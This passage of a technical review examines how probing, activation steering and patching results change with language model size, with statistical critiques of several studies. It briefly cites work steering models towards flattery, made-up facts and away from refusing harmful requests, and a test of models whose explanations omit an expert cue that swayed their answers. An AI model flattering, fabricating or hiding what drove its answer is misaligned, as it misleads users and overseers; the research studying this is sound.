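Only the last claim is directly about interventions such as patching, and it doesn't follow from the other two. A probe with thousands of dimensions to choose from can often find a direction that separates two groups of states, even if later layers don't use that direction.

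Probes work well at almost every size. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In every model, a linear probe could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the hidden state at the city's name. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found that probes were nearly perfect in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. If probes already succeed in the smallest models, poor separability can't explain why an intervention would fail there.

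In Gemma-2-2B, a probe can accurately read information from a layer where steering barely changes the output. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained probes on five kinds of prompt, including sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", and the probes were over 93% accurate at every layer. Steering the sequence prompts at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability of the intended answer by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

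Single neurons can be misleading in a similar way. Wu and colleagues looked for the neurons that best distinguished a concept from others. In one typical model, the gap between the concept and the rest was about 6 standard deviations on the examples used to choose the neurons, but about 2 on new examples. Forcing one of these neurons to be active damaged the output instead of producing the concept.

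### Steering in models of different sizes

Most of the evidence on whether concepts become easier to change in larger models comes from steering experiments. The results are mixed, partly because researchers measure different things.

Billa steered five Pythia models on 23 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold. The steering vector for each pair was the average state for prompts with one answer minus the average for prompts with the other. Billa also used the logit lens to measure how often the right answer was the top prediction at an intermediate layer, and counted a concept as steerable if this rate exceeded 10% at the best layer.

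| | 160M | 410M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable, of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average accuracy of the logit lens at its best layer | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Average rise in the answer's probability after steering | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The number of steerable concepts predicted using the logit lens rises up to 2.8 billion parameters and then levels off. The measured effect of steering, in the last row, more than triples between the 160M and 410M models. It is highest at 410M and shows no clear trend after that.

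The logit lens result also depends on how well the model can answer the prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the lens rarely showed the right answer on prompts the model got wrong. Larger models answer more of the prompts correctly, so they would probably have more "steerable" concepts even if their representations were no easier to change.

Wu and colleagues show how the strength of steering can create a false trend. They steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. When they multiplied each steering vector by the same number and steered at the same relative depth, the effect grew steadily with model size. But the same multiplier disturbed some models more than others, with the added vector between 12% and 27% as long as the state it changed.

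They then set the strength as a fraction of the state's length and chose the layer and strength for each model using separate concepts. They measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the target, such as Paris, relative to a control, such as Tokyo. Steering worked at every size. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of parameters, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.11 to +0.73.

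That is weak evidence that size makes no difference. Over the whole series, the interval runs from a fall of about 0.5 to a rise of about 3.3. A rise of 3.3 would be substantial, since the effects in four of the five larger models tested were between 4.5 and 7.1. In the fifth, Gemma-2-27B, the effect was 22.9, about five times that in the much larger Llama-70B.

Two other studies found that steering worked less well in larger models. In one, *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) used four methods to steer OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters towards four kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and made-up facts. Steering worked significantly better in the smaller model for 8 of the 16 combinations of method and behaviour, and in the larger model for 2, with no clear difference in the other 6.

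Deshpande and colleagues used a score that combined how strongly the text showed the behaviour, how coherent it was and how varied its vocabulary was. A model could therefore lose points for repetitive text even if steering changed its behaviour as intended. However, the smaller model also did better on average when they measured the behaviour alone. They used the same range of multipliers for both models, so the problem that Wu and colleagues identified could affect this comparison too. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two models.

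Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards or away from refusing harmful requests. Their fitted curve for the largest effect at any layer is

effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42 × billions of parameters)

This gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline is between the 7B and 13B models. The formula has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three models, so the close fit is no evidence that other sizes would follow the curve.

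Ali and colleagues suggest that the larger models do more computation after the steered layer, which weakens the effect of the added vector. If so, single-layer patches could also become weaker with size. But Ali and colleagues didn't scale the vector to the length of the state, so the effect may have been weaker simply because the vector was smaller relative to the state in the larger models.

None of these series measures whether changes are more selective in larger models, as they should be if representations overlap less. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found widespread side effects. Some were asymmetric. Steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. Overlap alone can't explain this, because two directions overlap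 by the same amount whichever one a researcher changes. Later layers must also affect the result, so wider vectors might not remove the side effects.

### Lagged coupling

Xun's study compares six Pythia models at eight points in training, on four kinds of task in which the model has to favour a designated answer. At each point, Xun measured how well a probe could read the relevant information, how well the model's own output distinguished the right answers, and whether adding the probe's direction to the model's state improved the output.

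Xun scored the first two by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored at least 0.99 in every model from training step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) onward. The output developed much more slowly. In Pythia-12B, its score rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the end of training.

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, steering the state along the probe's direction had no detectable effect beyond that of pushing it in random directions. In four cases, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the answer worse. It helped significantly only once, in Pythia-12B at step 8,000, and the benefit was gone by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 48.

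Information becomes readable before it affects the output, a pattern Xun calls lagged coupling. The lag did not shrink significantly with model size. A smaller replication with two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction.

Imprecise measurements limit the evidence on size. The typical effect of random pushes rose from 0.004 in Pythia-160M to 0.033 in Pythia-12B. The largest average effect of steering in the study was 0.016, which is below the noise in the 6.9B and 12B models. An effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed in these two models, where a benefit of scale should be clearest.

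The tasks may also be too simple to reveal much about concepts. After 2 billion tokens, Pythia models are only beginning to develop induction heads. A probe with near-perfect accuracy at that stage may be detecting something obvious that the model does not use, such as the wording of the prompt. Running the same probes on untrained models would help check this.

### From steering to patching

A successful steering experiment shows that later layers respond to a direction, so a patch along that direction is more likely to work too. But steering may require a much larger change in the activations than any natural difference between two prompts, as Shih and colleagues found, and a patch can only supply the difference between its two runs. This limit also makes patching better suited to comparisons across model sizes, because the researcher doesn't have to choose a strength for each model.

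Failed steering is weaker evidence about patching. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tested patches along a single direction on 29 grammatical tasks in nine Pythia models, including five of the six that Xun steered. In one task, the model continues "The author near the senators" with "is". The patch replaces the part of the model's state along one direction with the corresponding part from "The authors near the senators", which should change the answer to "are".

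They found the directions in several ways, including linear probes and DAS. For each layer, they took the largest effect of patching at any position in the sentence, then averaged these effects over layers. The score is how much patching changes the logit difference between the source prompt's answer and the target prompt's answer, without rescaling.

| Model | Accuracy without patching | Effect, probe direction | Effect, DAS direction | Selectivity, probe | Selectivity, DAS |
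|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 62% | 1.16 | 3.94 | 1.38 | 1.84 |
| 31M | 74% | 2.22 | 5.82 | 2.63 | 2.75 |
| 70M | 77% | 2.70 | 7.60 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
| 160M | 82% | 3.13 | 7.93 | 3.27 | 2.93 |
| 410M | 86% | 3.69 | 10.24 | 4.20 | 3.96 |
| 1.0B | 86% | 3.66 | 10.74 | 4.24 | 3.34 |
| 1.4B | 88% | 3.48 | 9.58 | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| 2.8B | 88% | 3.72 | 8.88 | 4.15 | 2.57 |
| 6.9B | 89% | 3.42 | 9.95 | 3.79 | 2.48 |

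Patching along a probe's direction multiplied the odds by about 15 in Pythia-70M and 41 in Pythia-2.8B. Random directions had almost no effect in any model, with scores of 0.05 or less. The effect of the probe's direction grew with model size up to about 410 million parameters and then leveled off, much as the models' accuracy did. There was no sign of a threshold between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters on these tasks.

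In the models that both studies cover, probe directions had large effects when Arora and colleagues used them for patching, but hardly any when Xun used them for steering. The studies used different tasks, so the contrast doesn't prove that patching would have worked on Xun's, but it does show that Xun's results don't rule out patching in these models.

DAS trains its directions and is powerful enough to make a model produce arbitrary answers, so Arora and colleagues also tested each method on control tasks with arbitrary answers and corrected its score. The selectivity columns give these corrected scores, which do not measure side effects on other concepts. From the 70M model to the 2.8B model, selectivity rises from 2.86 to 4.15 for probes but falls from 2.87 to 2.57 for DAS, so whether the larger model looks better depends on how the researcher found the direction.

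### Stable regions

Superposition suggests that larger models should respond more cleanly to a partial patch. Another finding suggests that they may also respond more abruptly. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, patched states that were mixtures of two natural ones. They took the last token's state after the first layer from two prompts, A and B, and ran prompt A with

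patched state = A + α(B − A)

The patch leaves the state unchanged at α = 0 and copies all of B at α = 1. Janiak and colleagues tried 50 values in between and measured how far the model's final state moved.

For dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The state seemed to cross a boundary between two regions, each with a stable output. For similar prompts, such as two that differ only in whether they end with "mist" or "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

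Janiak and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in two OLMo models and three Qwen2 models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in the larger models of both families. It also became sharper during training, and models with random weights showed almost no jump. They report similar results in several other families, including Pythia, but not in Gemma.

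If a larger model's output changes more abruptly between two states, a partial patch could look either better or worse in that model. Suppose a patch moves the model 40% of the way from one state to the other. If the output changes at a constant rate, the patch produces 40% of the full effect, but if the output jumps at the halfway point, it produces almost none. A patch that goes 60% of the way would produce 60% of the effect if the rate is constant and nearly all of it if the output jumps. Patches of selected features don't usually move a state along the straight line between two others, so the jump could come earlier or later. Still, a researcher who copies the same proportion of a state in a small and a large model could find a sharp difference between them even if both represent the concept equally well.

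## Whether activations transfer better between runs and between models as size grows

Copying a whole state avoids the problem of partial patches, but the later layers still have to be able to use the copied state. When it is copied into another run of the same model, those layers are the same ones that would have processed it in its original run. A different model's layers developed separately and may use other directions for the same information, so successful transfer between runs is not evidence of successful transfer between models, or vice versa.

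### From written reasoning to a direct answer

Mehrafarin and colleagues tested transfer between runs on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, using the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran each problem with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the final number. They saved the residual-stream vector at every token of the written reasoning, in roughly every second layer. They copied one vector at a time into the same layer of the direct-answer run, at the last token of the prompt, and let the model continue.

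| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy with a direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems that at least one patch solved | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Success rate of single patches, early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Success rate of single patches, middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Success rate of single patches, late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |

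The figures above 99% aren't very informative, because a problem counts as solved if any patch worked. Llama's solutions average about 170 tokens, so 16 layers give about 2,700 patches per problem. If each patch had only a 1-in-500 chance of producing the right number, independently of the others, 99.5% of problems would still have at least one success. The success rates of single patches are more informative. They range from 18% to 35% depending on the layer, which is better than the direct prompt alone.

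A patch could raise accuracy by carrying progress on the problem, such as an intermediate result, or by making the model write out its reasoning despite the instruction not to. The second is possible because the patch replaces the state at only one token, so the model can still attend to the problem in the earlier tokens.

Several results in Llama favour the second explanation. Patched runs gave the right answer 62.5% of the time when the model wrote a full solution, but 10.8% of the time when it gave a number straight away, which is hardly more than the 8.7% it scored without a patch. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often than states from the last quarter (33.6% versus 22.0%), even though the solution is nearly complete by the last quarter. With a state copied from a single early position and layer, the model solved up to 80% of the problems if it had room to write,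 which is close to its normal accuracy with step-by-step reasoning.

Success also depended on the kind of word whose state was copied. Copying states at verbs worked 42% of the time in Llama and 47% in Qwen, but copying states at the numbers going into a calculation worked only 13% and 12% of the time. Mehrafarin and colleagues give ten examples in which the original reasoning was wrong but a patch led to the right answer. In five of them, the new text begins with the word whose state they copied, such as "splitting" in a problem about a restaurant bill, so the model seems to have continued a sentence from that word.

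Some late states seem to contain an answer. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, states from the last quarter of the reasoning worked best, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations of position and layer.

As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced copied states with random vectors of the same length on 100 problems in Llama. They tested only patches that had already succeeded, and 20.7% of the random vectors also gave the right answer. They conclude that about a fifth of the effect comes from disturbing the model and the rest from the content of the state. But the real states have a 100% success rate in this comparison only because the researchers selected patches that had worked. The rate over all patches is about 26%, so random vectors might do almost as well as real states if both were tested on all of them. The selected patches also come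 disproportionately from easier problems, which would raise the random vectors' score. A better control would be to copy states from the reasoning on a different problem, because these would still push the model to write out steps but would contain no progress on the problem itself.

### The same patch on 25 tasks

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the experiment to 25 tasks with the same two models. They patched three late layers in each model: layers 27, 29 and 31 of Llama's 32, and layers 23, 25 and 27 of Qwen's 28.

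Averaged over the tasks, Llama answered correctly 17% of the time with a patch and 46% with the direct prompt alone. Qwen scored 28% and 52%, so patching lowered accuracy on average in both models. In both, the average patch beat no patch only on GSM8K and a second arithmetic task, which makes GSM8K an unusually favourable case.

Mehrafarin and Konstas then looked for a better vector for each question. They averaged the states that had produced the right answer (c⁺) and those that had not (c⁻), and turned the direct run's last state to point along

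c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

while keeping its length. Accuracy rose to 85% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, above the 69% and 77% that the models reached with step-by-step reasoning, and the models wrote about a tenth as many tokens. Pointing the state along c⁻ instead lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%.

These gains depend on knowing the correct answers in advance. On 22 of the 25 tasks, the answer is a single letter or a word such as "Yes". A late-layer state that has already made the model write the right letter will probably do so again, and so will an average of such states. Mehrafarin and Konstas acknowledge this dependence. When they trained a predictor to find the direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of the direct prompt.

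Averaging the directions over the questions in a task also gave no improvement (46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen). This is some evidence against a single "start reasoning" signal that works for every question, at least in late layers. But late states largely determine the next word, which differs between questions, so averaging may have removed the information specific to each question.

The two studies show that states from written reasoning can change a direct answer in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Neither tested a smaller Llama or Qwen model, so the effect could be weaker, equally strong or absent in models a tenth of the size.

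### Comparing sizes in the opposite direction

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) compare model sizes in *Bypassing the Rationale*, but they copy states in the other direction, from a run without reasoning into a run whose prompt contained supporting text and a cue to think step by step. This tests whether the model needs the original states at those tokens, not whether those states would help elsewhere.

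They measured how much the patch lowered the log-probability of the reference answer, and compared this with patches at the same number of randomly chosen other tokens:

index = (drop at reasoning tokens − drop at other tokens) / (sum of the two drops)

If the two drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The index is 0 if the reasoning tokens matter no more than the others, or if both drops are tiny.

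On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, the average index over all layers was 0.011 in Qwen3-0.6B, 0.056 in the 1.7B model, 0.000 in the 4B model and 0.001 in the 8B model. It was much higher in Phi-4-mini-reasoning (0.082) than in Phi-4 (0.007), which is nearly four times as large. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that dependence on the reasoning does not rise steadily with size, and suggest that training a model specifically to reason matters more.

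This is weak evidence on either point. The experiment used 20 questions per model, with no record of whether the models answered them correctly. The supporting text came from the dataset, so the experiment did not test reasoning that the models had written themselves. Two unrelated models, Phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, have identical entries in every column of the results table, which may be a copying error. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that an index near zero can also mean that the model had already moved the information to other tokens in earlier layers.

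The best evidence on size is Variengien and Winsor's request-patching, which worked in every model they tested, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Transferring a whole state between runs evidently doesn't require a large model when the task is simple. The effect of size on this kind of transfer hasn't been tested for written reasoning.

### Carrying a state into a different model

A state from one model can't simply replace a state in another. The two vectors may differ in width, and even if they don't, the first coordinate in one model has no fixed connection with the first coordinate in the other. Researchers therefore learn a translation from examples:

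1. Run both models on the same texts, and record the small model's state h and the large model's state g at the same tokens.
2. Find the matrix A and the vector b that make Ah + b as close as possible to g, by minimising the squared error over all the examples.
3. On a new text, take the small model's state, compute Ah + b, and write the result into a run of the large model.

For Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, whose vectors have 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions, A and b would contain about 21 million numbers. With fewer than about 4,100 example tokens, the map could fit its training data perfectly even if the two models' activations were unrelated, so it is evidence of similarity only if it also works on new text.

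Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used maps of this kind to copy states from a smaller model into a larger one of the same family. They inserted each state into a prompt meant to make the larger model put the state's contents into words, such as a repeated series of tokens ending with a placeholder for the state. They then checked whether the output revealed the token that the smaller model had been about to predict. This worked best when the source and target layers corresponded, and patches into early layers of the larger model were the most effective.

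In a second experiment, the prompt asked the model to describe a person, place or thing. The researchers copied the state at the end of each of 200 well-known and 200 obscure names from the first ten layers, and scored the resulting descriptions by their overlap with Wikipedia's. With the Vicuna chat models, copying from the 7B model into the 13B model generally gave better descriptions than copying back into the 7B model, for both groups of names.

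The description could be better even if no more information transferred, because the copied state only has to identify Diana, Princess of Wales, and the 13B model can then add what it knows about her. Ghandeharioun and colleagues similarly note that, in their method generally, the layers after the patch can add information to the state.

The results fit the target model's ability at the task more closely than its size. The larger Vicuna model did better as a target, but in the Pythia family, the smaller model described names better than the larger one, and copying activations into the larger model helped less.

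### Transferring a circuit instead of a state

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, asked whether researchers can predict which components matter in a larger model from those that matter in a small one. They estimated an importance score for each attention head and MLP in the small model, and learned a matrix that converts these scores into scores for the larger model's components. They did not move any activations between models.

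To train the matrix, they ran the larger model on a clean and a corrupted prompt and mixed the two activations at each component:

activation = m × clean + (1 − m) × corrupted

The predicted importance determines m, which lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the matrix to keep m low for as many components as possible while keeping the output close to the clean output. In the main test, the matrix was trained on five tasks and used to predict the circuit for a sixth.

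They scored a predicted circuit by how much of the model's performance it preserved, averaged over circuits of increasing size. An untrained matrix scored about 0.25. For multiple-choice questions, the table compares the best transferred circuit with one found directly in the larger model. The last column, calculated from their scores, is the ratio of the two after subtracting the untrained matrix's score from each.

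| Small → large model | Transferred circuit | Direct circuit | Transferred / direct | After subtracting the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

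Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer is strongest from Llama-3 1B to 3B and weakens as the size gap grows. But the three transferred Llama circuits score about the same, from 0.46 to 0.51. The percentages differ mainly because the direct method found a much better circuit in the 8B model than in the 3B model, so the 103% score reflects a weak reference circuit as much as successful transfer.

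The difference between the families doesn't depend on the reference circuit. Transfer raised the score 0.21 to 0.26 above the baseline in Llama but 0.05 to 0.12 in Qwen. This comparison is still rough, because the multiple-choice test has only 50 questions and each transferred score is the best of several training setups.

The controls suggest that the small model's scores help, but more on some tasks than others. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the components of Llama-3 1B, the result for multiple-choice questions fell from 0.48 to 0.27, close to the baseline. On an easy set of science questions it fell only from 0.47 to 0.40, so for that task the matrix had mostly learned which components of the larger model are generally useful.

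The method did badly on indirect object identification in the GPT-2 family. Circuits found directly in GPT-2 medium and large scored 1.42 and 1.30, but circuits transferred from GPT-2 small scored at most 0.25 and 0.30. GPT-2 small has one of the best-understood circuits for this task, so the small model probably doesn't lack suitable structure. The importance scores may be too crude, since they give one number per component and omit the connections between components.

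### Whether stronger models represent data more alike

If models become more similar as they improve, activations should be easier to move between large models than between small ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. It argues that images and texts are different records of the same events, and that networks that learn enough from either will represent similar relationships between things.

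"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three main reasons why different networks might learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the range further. Finally, a larger network can represent more functions, so it is more likely to be able to learn the best representation, if one exists. This last reason directly predicts that representations will become more similar as networks grow.

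They measured similarity by nearest neighbours. For each item, such as a captioned image, they found the k items closest to it in one model and the k closest in the other, then calculated the share of neighbours that appeared in both lists. If k is 10 and three neighbours match, the item scores 0.3. The similarity of the two models is the average score over all items. The score doesn't depend on the coordinates each model uses, so it can compare models of different widths.

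Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of visual tasks were more similar to one another than those that did badly. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. These comparisons use performance rather than size, but the better models are often larger, so the trend could come from either.

Similarity scores can also rise with a network's width or depth even when the representations haven't converged. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, compares how similar each pair of items is in one model with how similar the same pair is in the other. For vectors of independent random numbers, its expected value is approximately d/(d + n), where d is the width and n is the number of items. With 1,000 items, two unrelated sets of random vectors would score about 0.34 at Pythia-70M's width and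 0.72 at Pythia-2.8B's. The nearest-neighbour score that Huh and colleagues used doesn't have this particular problem, because with 1,000 items and 10 neighbours per item, random vectors of any width would share about 1% of their neighbours.

Depth can raise any similarity score if a researcher compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reports the best match. Two models as deep as Pythia-70M have 36 pairs of layers, and two as deep as Pythia-2.8B have 1,024. If the scores varied independently by chance, the best pair would be about 2.1 standard deviations above the average with 36 pairs and 3.2 with 1,024. A researcher can correct for this effect by shuffling the items in one model, repeating the search for the best pair, and measuring how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones.

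Even a corrected score would not show that activations transfer, because two models can represent the same captions as similar while their later layers use that information differently. The hypothesis makes transfer between strong models more plausible, but testing for transfer would require patching activations from one model into another and measuring the effect.

### Size, capability or closeness

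Closeness in size has predicted transfer poorly in the results so far. On the multiple-choice task, circuits transferred to Llama-3 8B slightly better from the 1B model than from the 3B model, and to Qwen-2.5 3B better from the 0.5B model than from the 1.5B model. These differences are small, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if closeness helped. Model family had a larger effect, with better transfer in Llama than in Qwen for every pair on this task.

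Indirect evidence suggests that transfer depends more on the target model's capability than on its size. The larger Vicuna model was a better target than the smaller one, but the larger Pythia model was not, which matches how well each model described names. Patchscopes and the circuit study mostly moved states from a smaller model to a larger one, so the target's size and the size gap between the models changed together. Moving states between two models of equal size, at several sizes, would test the effect of size more directly.

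When activations are patched between runs, the model's capability limits how much the patch can help. If copying a state from written reasoning works mainly by making the model write out its steps, it can help only a model whose written steps lead to right answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rises from 9% to 85% when it reasons in writing, so such a patch could improve its accuracy a lot. Chen and colleagues' Pythia models may gain nothing from step-by-step prompts, in which case even a perfectly transferred state would not improve their answers.

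## What a failed patch in a small model shows

A patch can leave a small model's answers unchanged, or make them worse, for at least five reasons. Only the last one in this table would mean that the model lacks the information the researcher was looking for.

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The model can't do the task | Measure its accuracy and logit difference on both prompts before patching |
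| The researcher patched the wrong layer or position | Copy every position of a layer, narrow the patch down, and repeat at the other layers |
| SAE reconstruction damaged the state | Encode and decode the state without changing any features |
| The effect is too small to detect | Calculate the smallest effect that the experiment would reliably find |
| The model doesn't represent the variable | Rule out the other explanations, then look for the variable in other forms |

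Any of the first three explanations could account for Chen and colleagues' result in Pythia-70M, because they patched only layer 2 and did not report the model's accuracy or a reconstruction test.

A failed patch can't prove that a variable is absent, even if the experiment passes every check. The model may store the variable in directions that the researcher didn't try, or spread it over several token positions. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) therefore treats a failed test as showing only that an effect is "not established" for the place, edit size and output measure tested.

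Searching every layer favours deeper models, just as it does with similarity scores. If patching has no real effect at any layer, the largest measured effect among Pythia-2.8B's 32 layers will still be about 2.1 standard errors above zero by chance, compared with about 1.3 among Pythia-70M's six. To avoid this, a researcher can choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

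The smallest detectable effect depends on how much the results vary. If the effect has a standard deviation of s across n problems, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 2.8s/√n at the usual 5% significance level. Chen and colleagues saw changes as large as 30 in either direction on single problems in Pythia-70M, so suppose s is 10. An experiment with 1,000 problems could then detect an average effect of about 0.9, but one with 20 problems could only detect an effect above 6. This limit must be calculated for each model, and it isn't always higher in small ones. In Xun's steering experiments, the largest models had the most noise.

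### When the model can't do the task

The rescaled score that researchers usually report becomes unreliable when a model can barely do the task. Suppose a small model has a logit difference of 0.3 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.4 in the patched run. Its score is

(0.4 − 0.1) / (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.5

which looks better than complete restoration. But random variation of 0.2 in the patched value would move the score by 1.0, to 0.5 or 2.5. In a larger model with a gap of 7.5 between the clean and corrupted runs, the same variation would move the score by only 0.03. An error of 0.2 in the small model's clean value could be worse still, because it could reduce the denominator to zero.

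More prompts help, but a weak model needs far more of them. If the patched value typically varies by 0.2 from prompt to prompt, reducing the uncertainty in the small model's score to 0.1 takes about 100 prompts, even with perfect measurements of the other two values. In the larger model, a single prompt is enough. Averaging the logit differences before dividing also helps, because otherwise a few prompts with tiny gaps can dominate the average score.

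A failed patch is informative about patching only if the model can do the task and the clean and corrupted runs differ clearly. It also helps to try a broader patch that should succeed, such as copying the states at every layer. If that doesn't restore the answer, as in two of the five models that Labiosa and colleagues tested against their 80% limit, a failed patch to one layer shows very little about whether patching works.

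A model that fails a task may still have relevant information, as Xun's probes showed in Pythia. Patching may fail to reveal that information through the model's answers, because the later layers don't yet use it.

### Thresholds that come from the measure

Even when results vary between prompts, a yes-or-no measure such as IIA can make steady improvement look like a threshold. Suppose we patch four models of increasing size and measure the margin, which is the logit of the source run's answer minus the logit of the target run's answer. A patch counts as a success if the margin is above zero. If the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every model, the success rates are:

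| Model | Average margin | Successful patches |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −1.0 | 2% |
| Second | −0.2 | 34% |
| Third | 0.3 | 73% |
| Largest | 1.2 | 99% |

A researcher who tested only the smallest and largest models would conclude that patching fails in the small one and works in the large one, even though the margins rise gradually with model size. The success rate can also hide improvement entirely. When the average margin rises from −3 to −2, the success rate stays practically at zero, while an equal rise from −0.5 to 0.5 takes it from 16% to 84%.

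In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made a similar argument about emergent abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. They argued that many of these sudden jumps come from measures that give no partial credit. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right. If its accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its accuracy on whole answers rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

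Comparing written text has the same drawback. Eftekharizadeh compared the explanations that three models wrote with and without an edit to their internal states. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the text could change only if the edit made a different token the most probable. Between 97% and 99.6% of the comparisons showed no change, although the edits had measurably shifted the token probabilities in two of the models.

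Chen and colleagues used log-probability, which is continuous, so a yes-or-no measure can't explain the contrast they found between the two Pythia models. Continuous measures can also show real jumps, and a jump in the logit difference would be much better evidence for a threshold than a jump in IIA.

### Control patches

The simplest control is an identity patch, which copies a run's own state back into the same place. The output should stay exactly the same, so any change points to a mistake in the code.

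With an SAE, an identity patch encodes and decodes the state without changing any features. Suppose this alone lowers the correct answer's log-probability by 3, and copying features from another run lowers it by 2. The copied features have then improved the result by about 1, even though the patch as a whole looks harmful. A researcher can avoid the damage by adding only the difference between two decoded states to the original:

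patched state = original state + decoded new features − decoded old features

If the features don't change, neither does the state.

Random vectors are a common control for general disturbance, but they may differ from real states in many ways besides lacking the relevant information. A state from a real prompt that differs only in the variable being tested is a better control.

The real patch and its control should also change the state by the same distance. Using directions of length 1 doesn't ensure this. A patch along a direction v moves the state by

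(source state − target state) · v

and this is large only if the two states differ along v. A direction fitted to the difference between two kinds of prompt will usually capture much more of that difference than a random direction does. The real patch then makes a larger edit than the control, and may have a larger effect for that reason alone.

### A result that passed its controls

Eftekharizadeh used several of these controls on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions that began with a cue, a sentence claiming an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The cue made Llama-3.2-1B about 30 percentage points more likely to choose that option, and the other three models 64 to 68 points more likely. When the models then explained their answers, they rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind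 the explanation still depended on which option the cue had named.

One test copied the states of several components from the answering run into the explaining run. This moved the output by 0.194 when the source prompt contained the original cue and by 0.189 when it contained a cue for a different option, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting a state from another run, regardless of the cue. In an earlier version of the test, a control prompt with no cue was shorter than the original, so its tokens didn't line up. This misalignment alone produced an effect as large as Eftekharizadeh had expected from the cue.

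In the main test, Eftekharizadeh edited the state's coordinate along one direction in which states for different cues differed. The edit either erased this coordinate or replaced it with the one from a run with another cue. A score of 1 would mean that the edit changed the next-token probabilities as much as changing the cue itself did.

One control was a random direction drawn to match the natural variation in the model's states, and the other was fitted by the same procedure as the real direction, but with the cue labels scrambled. To pass, the real direction needed an effect distinguishable from zero, and the control's effect had to be less than half the real one at the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. The control's effect also had to be within 0.1 of zero.

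| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Passed when replacing the coordinate (score 0.0005), but the edits were unequal |
| Qwen3-1.7B | No detectable effect of the real direction |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Score of 0.0028 when erasing the coordinate, but scrambled labels produced 61–76% of this |
| Qwen3-8B | Detectable but tiny effect when replacing the coordinate (score 0.0001), with unequal edits |

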